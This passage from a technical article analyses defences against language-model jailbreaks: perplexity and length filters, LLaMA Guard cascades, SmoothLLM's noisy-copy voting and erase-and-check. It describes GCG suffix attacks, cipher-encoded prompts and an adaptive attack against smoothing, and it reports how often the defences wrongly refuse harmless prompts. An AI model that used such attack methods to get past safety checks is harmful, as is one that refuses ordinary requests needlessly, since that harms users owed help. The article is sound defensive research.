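False alarms also don't fall evenly on users. If the 6.29% rate applied equally to everyone, a person who sent ten prompts would have about a 48% chance of at least one false alarm. But someone who writes polished English might never see one, while someone who pastes in server logs or writes in a language the scoring model predicts poorly might see them daily. The overall rate is a bad guide for those users. The usual remedy of rewording the prompt is also little help to them because, for example, a programmer can't reword an error message without changing what it says.

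### Taking length into account

Alon and Kamfonas reduced false alarms by adding the number of tokens in the prompt as a second input to their detector. Many of the ordinary prompts with huge perplexities were very short, but a GCG prompt can't be, because it contains both a request and a suffix. A perplexity of 3,000 is unremarkable for a four-token question but suspicious for a 40-token prompt.

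Prompt length can also help a detector catch a suffix diluted by ordinary text. With the earlier figures of 9 nats for each of 20 suffix tokens and 3 nats for each ordinary token, a prompt of n tokens averages 3 + 120/n nats per token. Its perplexity is about 400 at 40 tokens but only 55 at 120. A detector that takes length into account can, in principle, apply a lower threshold to longer prompts.

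The detector is a LightGBM classifier, which builds a series of decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors of the earlier ones. A tree can combine conditions, such as a perplexity above one value and a length above another. Alon and Kamfonas trained it on half of the attacks and 70% of the ordinary prompts, then used separate data to choose the cut-off with the best F2 score.

On the test data, the classifier had an F2 score of 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for the perplexity threshold of 1,000. It caught 355 of the 359 prompts with GCG suffixes but missed all 23 jailbreaks written by people. Without those 23, its F2 score was 99.1%, compared with 91.6% for the threshold.

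These results also reveal how many ordinary prompts it wrongly flagged. F2 can be rewritten as

F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP)

where TP is the number of attacks caught, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alarms. With 355 attacks caught and 27 missed, a score of 94.2% is possible only with one or two false alarms. The score of 99.1%, with four attacks missed, allows at most one. The classifier therefore wrongly flagged a single prompt out of about 26,000, a false positive rate of roughly 0.004%.

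At that rate, the service with 10,000 prompts would usually have no false alarms. But the classifier's harmless training examples came from the same collections as the test prompts, and these collections probably contained few harmless prompts that were both long and improbable throughout. A list of licence keys would fit that description, and so might a log full of random identifiers, a scanned page with garbled characters, or a long message in a language that GPT-2 predicts badly. All of these could have combinations of length and perplexity that the classifier had seen mostly in attacks, and taking length into account would make it more likely to flag them.

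Alon and Kamfonas say they would have liked data closer to the full range of real conversations. A developer with such data could retrain the classifier on it. This would take little compute because the classifier has only two inputs, length and perplexity. Some harmless prompts would still have the same length and perplexity as an attack, and the classifier could not tell them apart however it was trained.

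### Sending flagged prompts to another check

A false alarm does much less harm if the system paraphrases the flagged prompt instead of blocking it. Suppose paraphrasing spoils 10% of answers. If the system paraphrases only the 6.3% of harmless prompts that the filter flags, it would spoil about 0.6% of all answers to harmless prompts, compared with 10% if it paraphrased every prompt.

This estimate is probably too low, because flagged prompts are more likely than typical ones to contain code, names or identifiers that a paraphrase can ruin. Shi and colleagues expect paraphrasing to do the most damage to complicated prompts with many details, although they saw no loss of quality when they tried it on email summaries. They also mention keeping the suspicious text and changing the prompt around it, for instance by warning the model not to follow instructions inside a retrieved email.

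A developer can also send flagged prompts to a slower but more accurate classifier. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this with LLaMA Guard, a language model from Meta that detects prompts that break a safety policy. They used 724 attacks and 16,573 benign prompts, again chosen for their high perplexity. The system flagged a prompt only if both the first detector and LLaMA Guard flagged it.

The first detector, a running total of entropy, flagged 9,996 of the 17,297 prompts for LLaMA Guard to check. At least 9,272 of these were benign, so on its own the first detector would have blocked more than half of all benign prompts. The precision and recall after LLaMA Guard's check imply about 140 false alarms, or 0.8% of the benign prompts, compared with about 180 if LLaMA Guard had checked every prompt. Recall fell slightly, from 85% to 82%, because LLaMA Guard never checks the attacks that the first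 detector misses.

Perplexity was much less useful for choosing which prompts to check. A filter with five-token windows let 18% of the prompts skip LLaMA Guard, compared with 42% for the running total. Whole-prompt perplexity let only eight of the 17,297 prompts skip it. Ordinary traffic would contain more low-scoring prompts, so a larger share would probably skip the check. The first version of LLaMA Guard took about half a second per prompt on a high-end GPU, which is a tolerable delay for a few flagged prompts but a heavy computing load if every prompt is checked.

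A second check that takes less compute can detect one type of attack, in which prompts are disguised with ciphers or encodings, such as reversing the text or replacing each letter with another. In Zychlinski and Kainan's tests with three small models, perplexity alone didn't clearly separate these prompts from ordinary ones. The average number of characters per token did, because tokenizers break encoded text into short pieces. In one example, GPT-4o's tokenizer used 128 tokens for a 613-character passage in English and 294 for the same passage in cipher, so the average fell from 4.8 characters per token to 2.1.

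With thresholds between about 2.7 and 2.9 characters per token, the method classified more than 99% of prompts correctly for each of four tokenizers. But the clean prompts were all in English, and the method worked much worse on Chinese and Arabic. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore add a test that recognises text in other scripts by how GPT-2's tokenizer splits it.

This check could clear a short English question that a perplexity filter had flagged as possible encoded text. It couldn't rule out a GCG suffix, which Zychlinski and Kainan didn't test. A random licence key would probably fail the check, since tokenizers break both random keys and enciphered text into short pieces. Prompts like that need a check that takes account of what the user is asking for.

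## Randomised smoothing of prompts: noisy copies and a majority vote

Unlike a perplexity filter, randomised smoothing does not block prompts in advance. The method comes from image recognition, where it has stronger guarantees than any proved for chatbots.

### Smoothing an image classifier

An attacker can often make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing the pixels so slightly that people notice nothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image x, one adds random noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and takes the most common answer:

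g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + ε) = c )

Here ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change, so f receives nearly the same range of noisy images with or without the attack.

Cohen and colleagues proved how large a change g can withstand. If f gives the most common class with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, then no change smaller than R can alter g's answer, where

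R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, R is about 0.64. An attacker limited to changes of size 1.0 could change one pixel across its full range, or 1,000 pixels by about 3% of that range each.

The proof holds for any f. The defender only has to estimate the two probabilities for the given image, but Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image to do this, which took 110 seconds for each photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection.

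More noise gives a larger radius but lowers accuracy on unattacked images. Their smoothed ImageNet classifiers were right 67% of the time with σ at 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. They also trained f on noisy images, because a classifier that has seen only clean images may not recognise noisy ones.

### What changes with text

Text can't be changed by small numerical amounts, so noise in a prompt has to insert or replace whole characters. A chatbot also rarely writes the same answer twice, whereas an image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so a judge has to reduce each response to a 0 or a 1 before the majority vote.

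The attacks are different too. Image defences usually assume a change too small to notice. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out that a jailbreaker has no reason to hide the suffix from people, and that the suffix can be longer than the request.

Robey and colleagues kept the vote over noisy copies, but the proof used for images does not apply to their method. Their guarantee depends on an assumption about how easily noise breaks the attack, whereas the guarantee for images follows from votes that the defender can count. They also use the chat model without training it on noisy prompts.

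### SmoothLLM step by step

Their defence, SmoothLLM, has three settings: the number of copies N, the perturbation rate q and the type of noise. It works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the whole prompt. The request gets noise as well as any suffix, because the defender doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where it starts.
2. Perturb q% of the characters in each copy, drawing new characters at random from a set of 100 printable ones.
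3. Collect the model's response to each copy.
4. Have a judge score each response 1 if it is a jailbreak and 0 if it is not.
5. Set the vote to 1 if more than half of the scores are 1, and to 0 otherwise. A tie therefore counts for the defence.
6. Return a randomly chosen response whose own score agrees with the vote.

There are three types of noise:

- Insert noise picks q% of the characters and adds a random character after each.
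- Swap noise picks q% of the characters and replaces each with a random one. Despite the name, no two characters change places.
- Patch noise replaces a single unbroken run of characters that makes up q% of the prompt.

If most copies produce a jailbreak, step 6 returns one of the jailbreaks. The judge that Robey and colleagues used against GCG helps explain this seemingly odd rule. It searches the response for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and scores 1 if it finds none, so an ordinary helpful answer to a harmless question also scores 1. With this judge, the vote measures whether the model refuses at least half of the copies, and withholding every response that scores 1 would block nearly all useful answers.

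SmoothLLM needs N responses for each prompt, but a GPU can generate them together. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, Vicuna took about 3.7 seconds per prompt with two copies and 4.2 seconds with ten. Finding one GCG suffix took around 90 minutes on the same hardware.

### How well it stops GCG

GCG suffixes suit this defence because they are fragile. The search tunes a suffix to an exact sequence of tokens, and changing one character can alter several of them. Even two noisy copies, with 10% of the characters perturbed in each, greatly reduced the attack success rate (ASR):

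| Model | No defence | Insert | Swap | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98.0% | 19.1% | 13.9% | 39.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 52.0% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 11.0% |

Patch noise did worst, probably because a single run of changed characters can miss most or all of the suffix. With swap noise and more than six copies, the attack success rate (ASR) fell below 1% on both models. A perturbation rate of 5% was enough to halve the ASR.

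The two-copy results also indicate how fragile the suffixes are. An attack passes two copies only if it survives in both. If 13.9% of attacks on Vicuna did so under swap noise, a single noisy copy let through between 13.9% and 37% (the square root of 0.139) of attacks on average, depending on how much the suffixes differ from each other. Robey and colleagues also report that perturbing 10% of a suffix's characters can push the ASR below 1%, but their appendix says they measured this using the full defence with 2 to 10 copies, so the result doesn't show the effect of noise on one copy.

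With four copies or fewer, a noise rate of 20% sometimes gave a higher ASR than a lower rate. The model often replied that the prompt was a series of unrelated words and symbols. The judge counted this reply as a jailbreak because it contains no standard refusal phrase, so some of the recorded successes at high noise are errors by the judge.

Robey and colleagues' headline results are somewhat flattering, because they tried several values of N and q for each model and plotted the best combination. In another comparison, on a different set of harmful requests and with settings fixed at ten copies and a rate of 5%, SmoothLLM cut GCG's ASR from 58% to 1% on Vicuna and from 34% to 1% on GPT-3.5. But a perplexity filter also cut it to 1% on both models, without generating extra responses. Robey and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art results in the preprint, but only "improved robustness" in the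 abstract of the 2025 version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

The SmoothLLM paper also reports an adaptive attack. GCG needs gradients, which indicate how changing each token would affect the model's output, but it can't get them through SmoothLLM's random edits and vote. Averaging the gradients over noisy copies fails as well, because character noise changes how many tokens each copy contains. The adaptive attack therefore optimises suffixes against a version of SmoothLLM that perturbs tokens instead of characters, then uses them against the real defence. These suffixes worked no better than ordinary GCG suffixes, which is encouraging but rules out only one way of adapting the attack.

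*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that SmoothLLM had a smaller effect on a newer model. SmoothLLM reduced GCG's ASR from 95.2% to 8.6% on Vicuna-7B and from 49.4% to 0.8% on Llama 2, but only from 19.4% to 12.0% on Qwen2.5-7B. Fewer suffixes worked on undefended Qwen2.5, but most of those that did either still worked despite the noise or led the judge to misclassify the response.

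### What the vote adds

Let α be the probability that one noisy copy of an attacked prompt does not produce a jailbreak. The vote goes the defender's way if this happens in at least half of the N copies. Since the noise in each copy is independent, the probability of a successful defence is a binomial sum:

P(success) = Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

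Suppose there are ten copies and α is 0.8. The defence needs at least five of the ten to be free of a jailbreak, and the sum gives a probability of 0.994. If α is 0.4, the same vote succeeds with a probability of only 0.37, which is worse than a single copy. Voting amplifies whichever side is ahead:

| α for one copy | Vote of 2 | Vote of 10 | Vote of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
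| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.994 | over 0.999 |

The vote of two does surprisingly well because ties are common with two copies and count for the defence. The tie rule is also why a vote of ten beats a single copy once α exceeds about 0.42, slightly below one half.

The formula applies to one attacked prompt at a time, so putting an average α into it can mislead. Suppose noise always defeats half of an attacker's suffixes, while the other half have an α of 0.4. Ten copies would stop all of the first half and 37% of the rest, or about 68% overall, because extra copies don't help against a suffix that usually survives the noise. For the average α of 0.7, the table gives 0.95.

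Lin and colleagues offer a simpler rule that applies to any defence of this kind. The vote succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) )

It follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results is likely to differ from its expected value. The square root is the safety margin above one half, and it shrinks as the number of copies grows.

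The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the bound is far from tight with few copies, although Lin and colleagues describe the condition as required and the bound as tight. For ten copies and a 95% chance of success, the bound gives a minimum α of about 0.89, while the binomial sum gives about 0.70. With five copies, the bound gives an impossible probability above 1, while the binomial sum gives about 0.81. The gap narrows as N grows, and with 100 copies the two figures are about 0.62 and 0.58. The binomial sum is easy to compute, so a developer who knows α and N has little reason to use the bound.

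### How likely one noisy copy is to defeat the attack

The calculation now depends on α, which a defender can't know for an unseen attack. Robey and colleagues derive it by assuming that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the jailbreak fails when at least k of the suffix's characters have changed and works when fewer have. They count changes by comparing two strings of the same length position by position, so the definition fits swap and patch noise but not insert noise.

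For swap noise, α is then the probability that at least k changes fall inside the suffix. Let the prompt have m characters, of which s belong to the suffix, and let M be the number of characters that the noise selects, which is q% of m rounded down. The number that fall in the suffix follows the same distribution as the number of red balls in a handful taken from an urn:

P(i selected characters are in the suffix) = C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M)

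One adds these probabilities for every i from k upwards. There is also a small correction, because a random replacement has a 1 in 100 chance of being the same character as before. (The 2024 preprint prints M in place of s in the first factor, which appears to be a slip.)

Robey and colleagues' attacks on Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, including a suffix of about 96. For a prompt of that length, the formula gives the following probabilities with ten copies:

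| k | One copy, q = 5% | Vote of 10, q = 5% | One copy, q = 10% | Vote of 10, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | over 0.999 | over 0.99 | over 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.99 | over 0.999 |
| 8 | 0.01 | under 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

At a rate of 5%, the noise selects only eight characters. If k, the number of suffix characters that must change for the attack to fail, is 8, then all eight must fall in the suffix. This almost never happens, so the calculated protection disappears. Doubling the noise rate restores the protection. The guarantee is therefore very sensitive to k, which the defender has to guess.

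### A more realistic assumption

Strict k-instability is implausible because changing a single important character can ruin a suffix even when k is larger, and an occasional suffix may survive more than k changes. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested this on Llama 2 and Vicuna with 500 harmful requests, counting how often attacks still worked after a given number of character changes.

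The success rate declined gradually, never dropping suddenly to zero, along a curve of the form a × e^(−bi) + c, where i is the number of changed characters. For GCG on Llama 2 with swap noise, the fitted curve gives a success rate of about 5.8% after five changes and 2.0% after ten, and it levels off at 1.3%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that this remainder depends on how the jailbreak detector handles each model's outputs, so part of it may come from the detector. Success rates fell more slowly for PAIR, an attack that rewords the request in ordinary language and so has no fragile suffix to break.

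They replace the strict assumption with (k, ε)-instability, where a suffix with at least k changed characters still causes a jailbreak with a probability of at most ε. This gives a lower limit for α:

α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k selected characters are in the suffix)

Setting ε to zero recovers the strict rule for suffixes with k or more changes. For suffixes with fewer than k changes, the limit is conservative because it is calculated as if every attack succeeds.

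Kumarappan and Mehrotra give the example of an organisation that wants to stop GCG attacks on Llama 2 with a probability of at least 95%. It accepts an ε of 0.05, and the fitted curve first falls below 5% at six changes, so k is 6. For a prompt of 240 characters with a 100-character suffix and 10% noise, α is at least about 0.93. They recommend ten copies, but by the same formula the defence would already succeed with a probability of over 99% using two.

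That conclusion may not hold for every suffix, because ε is an average over many of them. A measured rate of 5% could mean that every suffix survives 5% of the time, in which case voting would stop nearly all attacks. It could also mean that one suffix in 20 survives every time. The defence would then fail against that suffix however many copies it used, and its overall success rate would stay near 95%. As Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge, the curve also has to be measured again for each model and type of attack, so the guarantee covers only attacks that behave like those measured.

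### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues' defence, erase-and-check, also examines altered versions of a prompt, but it deletes tokens instead of adding noise and doesn't take a majority vote. It runs before the chat model, using a separate safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe. To defend against suffixes of up to d tokens, it works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on what remains. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
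3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flagged any version, and safe otherwise.

If an attacker has added a suffix of six tokens, the version with the last six tokens deleted is the original request. A filter that flags the original request will therefore flag this version, whatever the suffix contains. Unlike SmoothLLM's guarantee, this one needs no assumption about how fragile the attack is.

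The guarantee depends on how well the filter detects plain harmful requests. With Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues detected 92% of those in AdvBench, so erase-and-check is certain to detect at least 92% of them on average after an attack within the limit. DistilBERT, a small language model that they trained as a classifier, detected all 120 of its test requests. Without the deletions, 20 adversarial tokens got every harmful request past the same classifier.

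Suffixes are the easiest case. If the attacker can insert one block of tokens anywhere, the defence has to try deleting every block of up to d tokens. If the added tokens can be scattered, it has to try deleting every combination of up to d tokens. For a prompt of 36 tokens and a d of 20, that means checking 21 versions for a suffix, 531 for a block and about 55 billion for scattered tokens. Kumar and colleagues therefore also tested a faster variant that checks a random sample of the versions. Checking 30% of them caught more than 90% of GCG suffixes, but this variant has no guarantee because the sample can miss the version with the adversarial tokens deleted.

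Kumar and colleagues considered a majority vote, which labels a prompt harmful only if the filter flags most of the versions, but its guarantee is much weaker. It may miss a suffix longer than half of d, because the versions that still contain part of the suffix could outvote the rest. Blocking a prompt when any version is flagged avoids this problem, but then a single mistake by the filter blocks a harmless prompt. With Llama 2 as the filter, accuracy on safe prompts fell faster when the defence checked for inserted blocks than when it checked only for suffixes, since there were more versions to misjudge.

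### Clean inputs are outside the guarantees

Kumar and colleagues' proof does not cover harmless prompts. They reasonably argue that nobody would attack their own harmless prompt to get it refused, but a filter can also refuse harmless prompts that nobody has attacked. When they tested for such errors, erase-and-check passed at least 97% of safe prompts in the suffix setting. Those prompts were short, tidy requests written by ChatGPT, such as one to describe the life of Marie Curie.

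The guarantees for SmoothLLM also cover only attacked prompts, and the defence counts as successful whenever the judge finds no jailbreak, even if the response is nonsense. Even with q at 100%, which makes a chatbot useless, the formula gives a success probability of almost 1. Lin and colleagues' bound has the same gap, since it takes α as given and doesn't account for what the noise did to the prompt. Even the guarantee for images covers only whether the answer stays the same, so a smoothed classifier can provably keep giving the same wrong answer. To know how well a smoothed chatbot answers ordinary questions, a developer has to measure it.

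## What smoothing costs on clean inputs

SmoothLLM adds as much noise to a harmless question as to a jailbreak, and the user receives an answer to a noisy copy. In published tests, this lowered accuracy on clean inputs by anywhere from a few percentage points to more than half of the model's score, depending on the noise and the task.

### How noise damages a harmless prompt

Swap noise at a perturbation rate q replaces each character with a probability of about q, so a word of n letters stays intact with a probability of about (1 − q)ⁿ:

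| Length of word | Intact at q = 5% | Intact at q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 letters | 86% | 73% |
| 5 letters | 77% | 59% |
| 10 letters | 60% | 35% |

Long words suffer most, and these are often the names and technical terms on which a question depends.

The type of noise also matters. In a prompt of 20 five-letter words, each followed by a space or punctuation mark (120 characters in total), a noise rate of 10% affects 12 characters. Swap noise scatters the changes and damages about eight words. Patch noise changes 12 characters in a row, so it damages only two or three words but may destroy them completely. Insert noise keeps all the original letters in order, which gives the model more information for inferring the damaged words.

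Models can often interpret misspelled words, so damage to a prompt doesn't always change the answer. Suppose a user writes, "Explain what causes tides. Answer in lower case, in exactly three sentences." If noise turns "lower" into "lowe#", the model will probably still interpret it correctly. If noise turns "lower" into "power", the model has no clear reason to avoid capitals. It may still explain tides very well in three sentences, but without following the instruction to use lower case.

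The words "lower", "case" and "three" contain 14 of that prompt's 76 characters. All three words are intact in about 54% of noisy copies at a rate of 5%, and in about 22% at a rate of 10%.

The majority vote doesn't correct errors caused by the noise, because it determines only whether the model answers, and the answer itself still comes from one noisy copy. If 40% of the noisy copies lose a constraint, the user gets a wrong answer about 40% of the time, regardless of the number of copies.

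Extra copies do reduce false refusals. Suppose that for one noisy copy in ten, the model apologises for not understanding, and the judge mistakes this for a refusal. With two copies, a single apology produces a tie, which SmoothLLM treats as a refusal, so it returns the apology. It would return an apology 19% of the time with two copies but about 0.2% of the time with ten.

### SmoothLLM's own tests

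Robey and colleagues measured clean accuracy on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna-13B with three question-answering benchmarks. PIQA asks which of two ways of doing an everyday task makes sense. OpenBookQA asks science questions with four options, and ToxiGen asks whether a statement is toxic. With 5% noise and 20 copies, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Benchmark | Guessing | Llama 2, no defence | Llama 2, patch | Llama 2, swap | Vicuna, no defence | Vicuna, patch | Vicuna, swap |
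|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50 | 76.7 | 70.3 | 64.3 | 77.4 | 71.9 | 66.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 33.8 | 25.6 | 24.8 | 33.1 | 25.8 | 23.2 |
| ToxiGen | about 50 | 51.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 52.9 | 49.4 | 48.8 |

In the main text, Robey and colleagues report that patch noise lowered PIQA accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. Swap noise lowered it by about twice as much but gave much better protection against GCG, so a developer who chooses patch noise for its clean accuracy gets a weaker defence.

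Even the PIQA figures understate the damage, because guessing gets half the answers right. Llama 2 scored 26.7 points above guessing without the defence and 14.3 points above it with swap noise, so it lost nearly half of its advantage. With patch noise it lost about a quarter.

Robey and colleagues describe the scores with and without the defence as particularly close on OpenBookQA and ToxiGen. They are close mainly because the models scored little better than guessing even without the defence. On OpenBookQA, both models were less than 9 points above guessing, and 5% noise lowered their scores to roughly that level. On ToxiGen, their scores without the defence were barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

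Noise of 2% lowered scores less. With 20 copies, Llama 2 scored 72.6% on PIQA under patch noise and 69.2% under swap noise, and both models kept most of their OpenBookQA scores. But at that rate SmoothLLM changes only three characters in an attack prompt of average length, so a suffix that still works after three changes would get past it.

The number of copies made a large difference on PIQA. With 5% swap noise, Llama 2 scored 55.1% with two copies, 62.1% with ten and 64.3% with 20. Robey and colleagues present the two-copy version as an efficient option that needs just one extra query, but at this noise rate Llama 2 scored only 5 points above guessing with it.

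They attribute the improvement to a better estimate of the majority vote. The published algorithm votes only on whether a response is a jailbreak, which shouldn't make the chosen answer more accurate. Voting on the answers themselves would, because on a two-option question the correct answers from several copies can outvote an occasional wrong one. It would also fit the flat scores on OpenBookQA and ToxiGen, since voting can't improve answers that are random guesses. If the scores did come from voting on answers, the gain from extra copies wouldn't carry over to requests for an email or a poem, where no two responses are the same.

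Robey and colleagues also ran SmoothLLM with ten copies on a set of prompts that test instruction following. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the noise increased. They consider the loss manageable at noise rates up to 5%, and in the abstract of the 2025 journal version they still call the trade-off "small, though non-negligible". Their question-answering tests stopped at 5% noise while their attack tests went up to 20%, so the best protection and the best clean scores in the paper don't always come from the same settings.

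### Larger losses at 10% noise

All four authors of SmoothLLM are also among the eight authors of *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, which came out as a preprint in 2024 and at a conference in December 2025. It proposes another smoothing defence and compares it with SmoothLLM, using ten copies and 10% noise. The team tested the same two models and GPT-3.5. Swap noise changed the scores as follows:

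| Benchmark | Vicuna-13B | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 46.8 → 18.7 | 44.7 → 14.3 | 64.3 → 34.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 86.9 → 58.7 | 90.4 → 67.9 | 94.8 → 74.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 76.4 → 54.2 | 69.0 → 46.4 | 86.4 → 67.7 |
| PIQA | 68.4 → 25.6 | 54.2 → 20.4 | 81.2 → 54.5 |

The instruction-following benchmark has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a number of sections or a fixed closing line. A response counts only if it meets every requirement. Swap noise reduced Vicuna's score by 60%, Llama 2's by 68% and GPT-3.5's by 46%. Patch noise reduced scores less on all three models, leaving Vicuna with a score of 29.2. However, 11.3% of GCG attacks on Vicuna succeeded with patch noise, compared with 2.7% with swap noise.

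The AlpacaEval score is the percentage of 200 prompts for which GPT-4 preferred the model's response to one by text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. It fell by between 22% and 32%, much less than the instruction-following score. A response that misses a detail can still be better than the older model's, so this kind of comparison probably understates the damage.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* gives an example of what goes wrong when smoothing is applied to a clean prompt. The prompt asks for a poem about missing classes, in four sections marked "SECTION X", ending with the exact phrase "Can I get my money back for the classes I missed?" Without a defence, Vicuna met all the requirements.

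Swap noise turned "SECTION" into "SEC$ION", and Vicuna copied the mistake into the headings of its poem. The poem also ended with a different phrase because the noise had garbled the required one. With insert noise, Vicuna left out both the section headings and the closing phrase.

Patch noise changed only the opening words of the prompt and left both requirements intact. Vicuna still followed neither, and its poem began with a string of gibberish. Noise can therefore spoil an answer without changing the words that state the requirements.

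More surprisingly, PIQA scores fell by more than 60% on Vicuna and Llama 2, about as much as instruction following, while OpenBookQA scores fell by between 22% and 33%. Vicuna scored 25.6% on PIQA, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Unless the noise steered it towards the wrong option, about half or more of its responses must have contained no usable answer. A multiple-choice prompt usually tells the model how to answer, and noise can damage that instruction too.

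These scores can't be compared directly with those in the SmoothLLM paper. Without any defence, the same version of Vicuna scored 33.1% on OpenBookQA in the earlier study and 76.4% in this one. On PIQA, it scored 77.4% and 68.4% respectively. The two teams must have posed or scored the questions differently, so only the drops in score within each study are informative.

### Erase-and-check on the same prompts

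Erase-and-check, which runs a safety filter on shortened versions of the prompt, also reduced the scores. Each chat model served as its own filter and checked 20 versions of each prompt. Vicuna's instruction-following score fell to 22.9 and Llama 2's to 20.0, while GPT-3.5 scored higher, at 55.2.

One flagged version is enough for a refusal, so if each of 20 checks independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the defence would refuse about 18% of harmless prompts. Checks on nearly identical texts are not independent, but the 2024 preprint reports similar false positive rates on the instruction-following prompts for Vicuna (17.5%) and Llama 2 (25.2%), though only 3.1% for GPT-3.5. For example, Vicuna refused the poem about missing classes because it flagged one of the versions as harmful.

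Refusals can't account for all of Vicuna's loss, though. Even if Vicuna would have met every requirement in the wrongly refused prompts, refusing them would have lowered its score by only 17.5 points, from 46.8 to 29.3. The measured score was 22.9. Erase-and-check doesn't alter the prompts it passes, so the remaining loss of more than 6 points must have another cause, perhaps in how the team ran the test. Refusals also can't fully explain why GPT-3.5 lost about 9 points at a false positive rate of 3.1%.

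This makes the clean cost of erase-and-check rather uncertain, especially as it refused so few of the tidier prompts in Kumar and colleagues' tests.

### A comparison with a perplexity filter

In May 2026, Lin and colleagues compared SmoothLLM, erase-and-check and a perplexity filter on the same 541 instruction-following prompts. They used smaller versions of some models, and added Qwen2.5-7B:

| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-3.5 |
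|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 36.6 | 61.6 | 63.2 |
| Perplexity filter | 37.7 | 36.2 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| Erase-and-check | 19.3 | 17.2 | 34.4 | 47.2 |
| SmoothLLM | 19.8 | 17.0 | 31.3 | 44.0 |

SmoothLLM cut the accuracy of the three open models by about half and that of GPT-3.5 by about 30%. Qwen2.5 had nearly the same accuracy as GPT-3.5 before smoothing but lost far more of it, so high accuracy on clean prompts doesn't guarantee high accuracy on noisy ones.

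SmoothLLM was a particularly poor trade-off for Qwen2.5, because it halved the model's accuracy on harmless instructions but reduced the success rate of GCG by less than half. The perplexity filter stopped every GCG attack on the three open models and lowered accuracy by less than one point. However, it stopped none of the study's fluent attacks on these models, while SmoothLLM stopped some.

Erase-and-check reduced clean accuracy by nearly as much as SmoothLLM, but presumably for a different reason. Since it doesn't change the prompts it lets through, it should lose accuracy only by refusing prompts. A fall from 61.6 to 34.4 would then mean that it refused at least 27% of the prompts, or about 44% if it was as likely to refuse prompts that Qwen2.5 would have got right as those it would have got wrong.

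Lin and colleagues argue that SmoothLLM loses accuracy because chat models rarely see the kind of garbled text it produces in training and may misread it. In their example, the prompt asked for a letter to a friend "in all lowercase letters". After their own disruption step, which perturbs words as well as characters, Vicuna wrote the letter with capitals and failed the test.

Lin and colleagues compare these defences with a method of their own, as does the semantic smoothing team. Researchers have less reason to find good settings for a competitor's defence than for their own. This is a bigger worry with Lin and colleagues, because the semantic smoothing team included people who had built SmoothLLM and knew how to run it. But both studies found large losses on instruction following, and SmoothLLM's developers themselves saw accuracy decline steadily as they added noise.

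### Why the perplexity filter looked so cheap

The filter's small loss depends a lot on the benchmark. Its prompts are mostly complete English sentences written for a test, like the one about the poem, and a language model can predict such sentences fairly well. When the filter passes a prompt, it leaves every character unchanged, so the model can still follow all of the instructions.

The drop of 0.4 to 0.7 points is only two to four of the 541 prompts. The filter may have flagged a few more, because refusing a prompt that the model would have failed anyway doesn't lower this score. If the filter was equally likely to flag prompts the model would have passed or failed, it flagged about 1% of the total. Jain and colleagues' whole-prompt filter flagged far more, 6.3% of AlpacaEval prompts.

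Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast within one study, *When LLM Defenses Backfire*. They tested 11 existing defences on six open models and were not proposing one of their own. A perplexity check left scores fairly stable on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects such as law and health. But it led to very high rates of outright refusal on 1,000 safe questions by real users, taken from Open Assistant. A developer who looked only at the exam scores would have missed these refusals.

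### Why instructions usually suffer more than multiple choice

An ordinary multiple-choice question indicates its topic in several words and often again in the options, so the model can lose a few words and still choose correctly. But a constraint such as "in lower case" usually appears only once, in two or three words, and if those are lost, the model cannot recover it from the rest of the prompt.

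Strict scoring, which gives no credit to a response that misses any constraint, increases the measured loss from smoothing. If a prompt has three constraints and each independently has an 80% chance of surviving the noise, all three survive only 51% of the time. On a multiple-choice test, by contrast, a model can still get some answers right by chance when the noise has made the questions unreadable, provided it names one of the options.

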